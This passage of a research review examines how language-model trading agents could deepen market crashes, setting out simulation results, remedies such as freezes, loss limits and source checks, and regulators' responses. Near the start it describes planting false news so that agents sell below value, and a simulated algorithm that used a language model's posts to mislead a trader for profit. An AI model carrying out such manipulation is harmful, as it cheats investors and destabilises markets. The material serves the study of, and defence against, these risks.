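In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents decided, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. In such runs, the agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below value. The investors ended 5.2% worse off than if they had held, and 10.5% worse off with 800 agents. Someone who had bet on a fall before planting the news would have profited without tampering with any agent. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which a learning algorithm discovered a related scheme by itself. The algorithm controlled a language model's posts on an artificial social network, learned to mislead a trader that followed sentiment, and raised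 its own profit by about half.

The other two shocks involve no news, so their effects depend on how each model reacts to a falling price. The table shows the average deepest fall in price.

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Sell program | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Outside crash | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

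Luna's agents ignore price changes when there is no news, so they add nothing to either fall. DeepSeek's agents sell once they are losing money. The sell program became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. With 800, the outside crash deepened to 23.7%. Gemini's agents buy part of the dip, but 800 of them still turned the sell program into a flash crash in 92% of runs.

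DeepSeek's agents therefore behave much like savers who share a loss limit, although nobody gave them one. The first two views of the danger overlap here, because a shared model can itself produce a shared selling rule.

Accurate news can also make prices fall too far. When Wang and Saxena lowered the fundamental value by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. The agents' investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. The agents were right that the stock was worth less, but each sold everything without considering how far the price had already fallen or how many others were selling.

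### Likeness and timing

A crash after false news requires many agents to sell, and to sell at about the same time. Wang and Saxena varied both conditions. The table shows results for DeepSeek's agents, except in the row with mixed models. Some settings have 30 runs instead of 50, which is why the main setting shows 93% here.

| Setting | False news crashes the market, 200 agents | False news crashes the market, 400 agents | Depth of the outside crash, 400 agents |
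|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor styles | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| A decision every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Mixing the three models gave almost no protection against false news, because all three sell on it, but it did make the outside crash shallower. The 12.8% result is close to 12.4%, the average for the three models separately, so the benefit seems to come simply from replacing some of DeepSeek's agents with ones that sell less.

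To create the five styles, Wang and Saxena added a sentence to the prompt describing the client as a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. DeepSeek then answered "sell" after the false news 67% of the time, down from 100%. That left too few sellers for a crash in most runs with 200 agents, but enough with 400. Luna's momentum traders sold when prices fell, so 400 Luna agents deepened the outside crash to 12.7% and turned the sell program into a flash crash in every run, which they had never done with the single original prompt.

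The outside crash reached 35.9% when agents decided every 60 seconds, compared with 24.6% when they decided every 120 seconds. The faster agents sold into the crash sooner and deepened it because the value traders had less time to absorb each wave of orders. This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that faster decisions make crises more severe, though here the effect comes from agents reacting to price without trying to guess what others will do.

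Splitting each sale into smaller orders removes the bursts of selling but barely changes how many shares arrive per minute. It therefore prevents a crash with 200 agents, when only the bursts are large enough to cause one, but not with 400, when the average flow is enough.

Separate clocks had the largest effect. When each agent had its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, the orders spread out, and the false news crashed a market of 400 agents in only 13% of runs. No other setting in the table prevented most crashes at that size, though the paper also tests preventive controls. With 600 agents on separate clocks, the market still crashed in 97% of runs.

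Real agents do not share a clock, so this setting is probably closer to practice than the main one. However, its agents still notice news only at their next scheduled decision. If they started work as soon as a headline arrived, their orders would cluster again, especially if they ran on the same model and took about the same time to reason.

### Why deeper markets need more agents

If the orders arrive evenly, the number of agents that it takes to push the price a given distance below value is roughly:

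(fall in dollars × value traders' demand × length of the decision cycle) ÷ (shares per agent × proportion of agents that sell)

With the main settings, a crash takes (5 × 80 × 240) ÷ (300 × 14/15), or about 343 agents. Doubling the value traders' demand and halving the price impact doubles that number, and so does halving each agent's position. Uneven orders can crash the market with fewer agents, and did so with 200.

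Wang and Saxena tested markets two, five and ten times deeper, multiplying the value traders' demand by that factor and dividing the price impact by it. When they multiplied 300 agents by the same factor, the market crashed in 96% to 100% of runs, in line with the formula. When they multiplied 200 agents by it, the market crashed in at most 24% of runs, compared with 92% for 200 agents in the original market, because a larger population spreads its orders more evenly.

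When Wang and Saxena doubled the number of value traders without changing the price impact, 400 DeepSeek agents increased the price drop caused by the small sell program from 1.3% to only 2.2%. False news still crashed that market in every run with 400 agents. The agents turn a modest sale into a crash only when the market is thin, but false news makes them sell even when the price has not moved.

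A market five times deeper than the main one takes 1,500 agents to crash. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, while Robinhood's figures imply an average of about $1,700 per agent account. About 27,000 average accounts, almost a fifth of the total, would have to hold only that stock to match the simulated agents' holdings.

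In the opening case, the savers' $40 million of sales equal those of about 1,330 simulated agents, enough to crash a market about four times as deep as Wang and Saxena's main one. The danger depends on how much of one stock the agents own compared with how much buyers will take in a few minutes, so the number of accounts alone is a poor measure of it.

### Other stress tests of similar agents

Few other studies can show how many agents it takes to crash a simulated market. Ross and colleagues simulated both deep and thin markets but did not vary the total number of traders.

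Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 stress test by Apte, which found that sharing a prompt concentrates the actions of language-model traders. Ren and colleagues report that in StockAgent, another simulated market, the choice of underlying model changed how the market behaved. Both results are consistent with the difference between Luna's and DeepSeek's agents and with the effect of the five styles.

*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) separates whether an agent trades from which way it trades. It puts 15 agents in a market with an order book for 25 rounds. They act one after another in random order, so an agent may face a price that earlier agents have already moved. After a news event, the study measures how much agents act together in that round and the next two. Whether agents trade matters because a model's share of the installed agents can differ greatly from its share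 of the orders. In Wang and Saxena's mixed population, a third of the agents followed Luna, but they placed none of the orders when only the price had moved.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to judge agents one at a time. In its model, a herd-follower raises its holding by a fixed step after the price rises and lowers it by the same step after the price falls. If the step is a quarter of the full position, the agent can suffer at most four bad periods in a row before it has sold everything. Viewed alone, it therefore has frequent but brief trouble. But periods of market stress last longer on average when there are more herd-followers, because their selling makes another bad period more likely. Arbitrageurs, who trade against the last price move, make another bad period less likely.

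### How far to trust the numbers

The agents' behaviour is based on nine answers for each combination of price change, news and position. Wang and Saxena checked how much this matters by repeatedly drawing new sets of nine from those answers. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the depth of the outside crash mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. The proportion of sell programs that turned into crashes varied from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents. The Gemini result therefore shows little more than that such amplification is possible. The false-news result is much more reliable, because DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every answer.

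Wang and Saxena also replaced the table with live decisions by Luna for the ten minutes after the news, using 10,003 calls to the model. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same results as with the table. Luna's inputs included prices that its own agents had already moved, so the crash does not depend on how the table fills the gaps between situations.

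However, these agents are much simpler than real products. Each decides from one short description of the market, with no memory and no way to look for a second source. Luna's replies to the old hoaxes suggest that some models would look for one if they could. A version with simulated analysts and a risk manager reacted to the bad news in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the simple prompt alone caused the selling. But that version still ended with one model reading one unsourced claim.

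The value traders are the least realistic part of the simulation. They know the stock is worth $100 even when the news suggests otherwise, and they never run out of money or panic. Real buyers could not be sure a report was false, and in 2010 buy orders almost disappeared. With half as many value traders, the outside crash reaches 18.4% before any agent trades.

The simulated buyers may also be too passive. They buy at a fixed rate for each dollar of mispricing, so the price cannot recover until the selling slows. In 2010, new buyers came in after a five-second pause, and prices rose while most of the fund's contracts were still unsold. But once the simulated selling ends, the value traders close at least half the remaining mispricing every 22 seconds, whereas the real recovery took 23 minutes. These errors bias the results in different directions, and the simulation cannot show which would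 have the larger effect.

The simulated market has only one stock, which suits a false report about one company but not a fall in the whole market. Agents cannot move their money into another stock, as Kohli's agents could. Losses cannot spread either, because there is no other market and no investor has a lender who might demand more collateral. In the 2010 flash crash, arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to individual shares.

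The simulation also has no human intervention, so the company never denies the story and no client has to approve a sale. If 卜 is right that Robinhood's in-app agents ask for approval by default, waiting for approval would probably spread the selling over at least as much time as the separate clocks did. The simulation is a better guide to agents with full authority to trade.

Xia and colleagues likewise treat simulated markets mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, and consider it plausible that similar agents could cause a flash crash. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the numbers of agents they simulate correspond to a thinly traded stock. They propose calibrating ABIDES, a more detailed exchange simulator, to a particular stock's order book, which would replace the market depth they chose with a measured one. The result would still depend on how many agents own that stock, which models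 they use and how closely their decisions coincide.

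## Whether diversity, delay or hard limits prevent a crash

The simulated markets crash only when many agents want to sell, their orders arrive together, and the falling price sets off more selling. A remedy can prevent any of these conditions. Kohli tested remedies in his five-year market of 20 stocks, and Wang and Saxena in their one-hour market of a single stock.

Kohli compared each remedy with an otherwise identical market in which agents manage 5% of all shares. He again measured tail selling, the worst falls in the index that the agents' own trading causes. To measure the cost to clients, he calculated the guaranteed yearly return that a client would accept in place of the portfolio's uncertain one. The table gives changes in that return in basis points, with margins of error in brackets.

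| Remedy | Change in tail selling | Change in clients' yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| More personal views | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
| Strong random noise in views | +12% (±4) | −226 (±26) |
| Varied overlay settings | −52% (±6) | −2 (±28) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% (±10) | +54 (±53) |
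| Cap on agents' combined trading | −35% (±4) | 0 (±21) |
| Varied settings, five-day trades and the cap | −63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |

### Diversity of models and views

Spreading clients over ten equal providers did not reduce tail selling, because concentration among providers had not increased it. Diversity still limits the damage when one provider's model fails, and more personal views can reduce crowding in individual shares.

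Kohli raised the personal part of each agent's view from 40% to 80% of the variance. The price moves that agents caused in single shares, measured relative to the index, shrank by 10%, or by 15% among agents that acted strongly on their views. Total moves in single shares shrank less, by 4% (within the margin of error) and 9% respectively.

Private randomness made models' choices less alike in the minority game, but adding random noise to each agent's view caused excessive trading in Kohli's market. With the strongest noise, agents changed their views so often that they traded 11 times the value of their portfolios a year, compared with about once before. The extra trading cost clients more than two percentage points of return a year.

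### Varied rules and slower trades

Varying the overlays did more than any other single remedy in the table. Kohli gave clients different volatility targets, loss limits and lengths of memory for past price moves. If measured volatility rises from 10% by one point a day, agents whose clients all have a 12% target start selling on the same day. With targets from 11% to 15%, they start on different days, and the market can absorb some of the early sales before the later ones arrive. A sudden jump in volatility would push every client past its target at once, but agents that average over more past days would register the jump more slowly.

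Spreading trades over several days also helped, and clients gained because slower trading moves prices against them less. When trades were spread over five days, agents traded about 40% less in total, probably because an agent that changes its view halfway through can drop the rest of the trade.

Part of the gain from spreading trades over ten days may come from measuring the fall in price over only five. Under Kohli's rule for price impact, a sale spread over ten days moves the price about two-thirds as far in its first five days as an immediate sale would, and about nine-tenths as far by the end. Spreading the sale therefore mainly slows the fall, though this gives buyers more time to step in.

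When agents' combined orders exceed 20% of a day's volume, the cap limits them to 10%. On its own, the cap restricted trading on 14.6% of days. Combined with varied settings and five-day trades, it restricted trading on only 0.7% of days, because orders rarely reached the threshold. A tighter cap cut tail selling by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

The 63% reduction from the combination stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed 14 assumptions one at a time, including the square-root rule for price impact. Across the same changes, the estimated gain to clients ranged from −103 to +273 basis points. None of these estimates differed measurably from zero, so it is unclear whether the combination helps or hurts clients.

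When every provider received a false signal, the combination also reduced the fall in the index from 1.22% to 0.64%. In the replay of 2020, it cut the amount the agents added to the fall from 8.6 points to 2.5, but with a margin of error of 2.6.

Kohli's market has no traders who sell ahead of the agents, so it may overstate how much delay helps. In 1987, some institutions sold ahead of the portfolio insurers, and a rule that makes agents sell slowly would create a backlog of sales for others to exploit.

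### Why volatility rules and loss rules need different remedies

Kohli also ran markets in which every agent had a volatility target but no loss limit, and markets in which every agent had a loss limit but no volatility target. Agents managed 10% of the market in both cases. The table shows the change in tail selling.

| Agents' rule | Varied settings | Trades spread over five days |
|---|---|---|
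| Volatility target | −65% (±20) | −19% (±14) |
| Loss limit that sells half the holding | −8% (±12) | −34% (±17) |

His simplified theory had predicted the opposite. Volatility depends on the squares of daily price moves, so a 5% fall in one day adds 25 to the sum of squares, while five daily falls of 1% add only 5. The total loss is about 5% either way. Slower sales should therefore reduce the selling triggered by volatility targets but not the selling triggered by loss limits.

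The theory considers only how agents react to price moves they cause themselves. In the full simulation, most of the volatility that triggers the targets comes from news about the companies, which slower trading cannot change. Varying the agents' settings does help, because they no longer respond to the same news on the same day.

The same loss limit already takes effect at different share prices for different clients, because they hold different proportions of shares. A client with 90% in shares reaches a 15% loss when shares fall about 17%, and a client with 45% in shares reaches it when shares fall by a third. Giving clients different limits adds little to this variation. But each breach leads to a large sale, and spreading that sale over several days lets the market absorb some of it, so the price falls less and fewer other clients reach their limits.

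These estimates come from six random histories and have wide margins of error. They still suggest that platforms should vary the settings of volatility rules and slow down sales that follow losses.

### Freezes, loss limits and stop-loss orders

Wang and Saxena tested controls that work without waiting for a language model:

- An automatic freeze stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls, within one minute, by more than three times its usual one-minute movement.
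- A loss limit stops an agent from trading, without selling its shares, once it has lost 3% of a full position. It uses the broker's prices, so false text in a news feed cannot change it.
- A source check lets an agent act on a report only if a second source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. It also includes the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks.

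| Control | False news | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The source check works only against false news, and only if it is reliable for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. The hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed had spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Checking only the sender would probably not have caught any of them.

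The loss limit acts too late against false news, because agents sell before any of them has lost money. Six per cent of false-news runs with the limit still crashed. The freeze can start after the first few sales, because one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by $0.12 and a few sales in the same minute can be enough to trigger it.

That sensitivity also causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three to five times the usual movement reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. The simulated market has constant background noise, but a real stock moves more around company announcements, so a useful threshold would be harder to set.

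Freezes and loss limits could trap investors in a stock whose true value has fallen. When Wang and Saxena lowered the stock's true value by 8%, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value with both controls in place, whereas the agents pushed it far below without them. But the simulated value traders knew the new value immediately, which real buyers would not.

The most important feature of a loss limit is what happens when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena replaced the limit that halts agents with a stop-loss order, which sells the shares once the loss reaches 3%. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents to their limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more agents to theirs. If all 400 agents sold at the same moment, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48, even if each share sold moved the price only as much as it does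 in calm periods. The freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders run automatically on the broker's prices and bypass it. With the freeze in place, the outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs.

These collapses are so large because the market is thin and has few buyers. The mechanism is the same as in portfolio insurance, and the loss limits in Kohli's simulation also trigger sales.

If an investor has borrowed to buy shares, the lender can sell them to recover its money even after a halt stops the agent from trading. Neither simulation includes this limitation.

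### Why the exchange pause never started

The US rule for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps the price of a large stock within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, and the old hoaxes triggered none in 1,500 runs.

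The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the five-minute average falls along with the price. Suppose a stock drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The average is then $96.80, which puts the lower edge of the band at $91.96, so the price does not reach it. An instant drop would have reached the edge at $95.

In the outside crash, which is faster, trading paused twice per run. The pauses reduced the fall but did not remove the agents' contribution to it. In 2010, prices steadied after a five-second pause in futures trading, which is some real-world evidence that pauses can help. The trigger for that pause was a check for orders that would push the price too far, rather than a moving average.

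The US also has a market-wide circuit breaker, which stops trading when the share index falls 7% in a day. It cannot help with a crash in one stock. In Kohli's market, agents managing 15% of all shares lowered the index by about 2.2% in the worst 1% of five-day periods, so trading would stop only if other causes had produced most of the fall. He concludes that such breakers remain necessary but act late.

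### Rules written for one firm at a time

Trading rules already require some limits outside the decision-making software. Wang and Saxena point to Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires brokers with access to exchanges to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires firms to check orders before they reach the market and to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Ren and colleagues add that the standard also covers testing before use, real-time monitoring and record-keeping.

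None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a full version of such limits. None of the seven with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the language model. A broker's own checks would still apply to an agent built from one of these designs.

These rules would do little in the opening case. Each saver sells $4,000 of shares they own, so no order breaches a credit limit or looks faulty. A broker could cancel the orders if its staff noticed the pattern in time, but it would not see the sales through other brokers.

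In April 2026, US regulators replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Ren and colleagues note that the new version does not cover agentic AI.

### What officials proposed in 2026

Breeden came closest to proposing a market-wide remedy when she raised the possibility, in her June speech, of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She presented both ideas as questions to explore in simulations. She was firmer about human approval, saying that relying on it for every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing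 frameworks were sufficient.

The Bank of England's November assessment is more cautious. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) calls for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing of AI models but does not propose limiting agents' trading. The Committee also reports that leveraged exchange-traded funds in South Korea and hedge funds cutting their borrowing had recently amplified market falls, and both are conventional sources of forced selling.

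From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms will have to report which outside suppliers they depend on. The reports could show how many firms use the same model provider, but they may miss agents that customers connect to their brokers themselves, because the brokers have no contract with the customers' model providers. The Committee also expects the UK's regime for critical suppliers to address only some of the risks from frontier AI.

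Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also cites an October survey of financial firms, in which some 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents, so the share used for trading is unknown.

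Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that in 2024 Hall, the outside member of the Committee, called for rigorous testing of trading agents and said that firms would hold their heads of trading responsible if anything went wrong. According to Jakubowski, Hall warned in a November 2026 speech, which the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*, that agents could collude. Holding a manager responsible gives a firm a reason to control its own agents, but it helps less when each firm's agents behave sensibly and their combined sales cause the harm.

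Officials are still gathering information. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that a consortium on AI would report in 2026 on concentration among model providers and contagion accelerated by AI. Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by agents at registered brokers.

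### How a supervisor could measure the danger

Counting model providers would be the obvious way to monitor shared models, but it predicted nothing about market-wide selling in Kohli's simulations. He proposes a fragility index that needs only the agents' total orders, public prices and an estimate of price impact:

Fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s ÷ (1 − κ)

Y is the constant in the square-root rule, σ is the index's typical daily move, and s is the typical size of agents' daily net orders as a fraction of the day's trading volume. κ is the loop gain, which a supervisor estimates by multiplying how far prices move with agents' orders by how much agents sell after prices fall. The fragility index is 24 if Y is 1, σ is 1.2%, s is 4% and κ is zero. It rises to 30 if κ is 0.2.

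Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen features. He computed each measure from the first half of a five-year run and used it to forecast tail selling in the second half. He fitted the forecasts on 160 markets and checked them on the other 80. In the table, a score of 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Measure | Accuracy on the 80 new markets |
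|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' total orders | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 |

The index did just as well without the loop gain, so its accuracy came from the size of the agents' orders, market volatility and price impact. Its forecasts were off by 39 basis points on average, compared with tail selling of 87 basis points in a typical market. The simulated markets also follow the price-impact rule that Kohli used to build the index, an advantage it would not have with real data.

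The fragility index could also miss a sudden reaction to news. Luna's agents traded only on headlines, so their orders in quiet times would give an index of zero, even though they crashed the market after the false report. A supervisor would need to test how agents react to invented news as well as watch their trades.

The total orders are hard to obtain because no firm sees its rivals' trades. In Kohli's solution, each firm divides each client's net trade by that client's usual trade size and adds up the results. Cryptographic software then combines the firms' sums without revealing any of them, and adds random noise to hide individual clients.

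The combined sum also shows how independently the agents trade. The effective number of agents is the number of clients squared, divided by the average squared sum. If 1,000 clients trade independently, the average squared sum is about 1,000, so the effective number is about 1,000. If they always buy or sell together, the average is 1,000,000 and the effective number is one.

With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tried, the noise changed the estimate by only 0.2% in a typical case. The noise had a larger effect when he used the noisy total to trigger the cap on trading. The cap then applied on extra days, about 23% of all days, and cut tail selling by 24% instead of 41%. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference. Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts are close to the smaller number, so a supervisor might have to accept weaker privacy or combine several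 days of data.

### What the records of live agents lack

A supervisor who detects a wave of selling would next need to know why it happened. Existing audit trails show who ordered what and when. According to Ren and colleagues, a reviewer would also need evidence such as the information the agent had, its model version and instructions, its memory, and any human approval. None of the published studies they reviewed records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, though firms may keep fuller records privately.

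A supervisor needs each agent's model version and inputs to tell whether two agents sold because they shared a model, read the same report or followed the same loss limit. Each cause calls for a different remedy. An agent's own explanation may be wrong, so the best test is to rerun the decision with and without a suspected input. Few studies keep enough information to do this.

Even detailed logs may not reveal which agent caused a failure or at which step. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failures in groups of cooperating agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Tracing a sell-off across thousands of agents at different firms would be harder.

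### What firms would do without a common rule

Firms have a reason of their own to check sources, because clients lose money when agents sell on a hoax. Slower trading also benefits clients on ordinary days. In a crash, however, each firm has a reason to sell before the others, like the investors who left the fund because they expected others to leave. A common minimum time for large sales could reduce this rush to sell if it covered most sellers.

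A freeze helps a firm's clients if the price recovers, but if the bad news is true and other firms keep selling, the clients sell last. Wang and Saxena applied each control to all the agents, so their results do not show whether one firm would gain by adopting it alone. They cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switches for AI models or no procedures for reporting failures, which suggests that many firms do not adopt even basic controls unprompted.

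Stop-loss orders limit one client's loss, but they become dangerous when thousands of clients use them. A firm that replaced them with halts would have to explain to clients why their agents no longer sell when prices fall. Kohli argues that supervisors should treat the settings of these rules as a matter of market stability.

Varying those settings costs clients almost nothing, and a firm could do it without consulting its rivals. But most of the benefit goes to the rest of the market, and the firm would have to justify giving similar clients different limits, so a supervisor would probably have to require it. The cap on agents' combined trading also needs a common rule, because no firm can calculate the total.

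Treasury agents need separate remedies because a halt in share trading does not stop bank transfers. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside software's access to customer accounts, partly because it is unclear who pays when an agent makes a bad transaction. These restrictions might slow a run, but a bank that introduced them during one could alarm its depositors. Neither simulation includes deposits, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.
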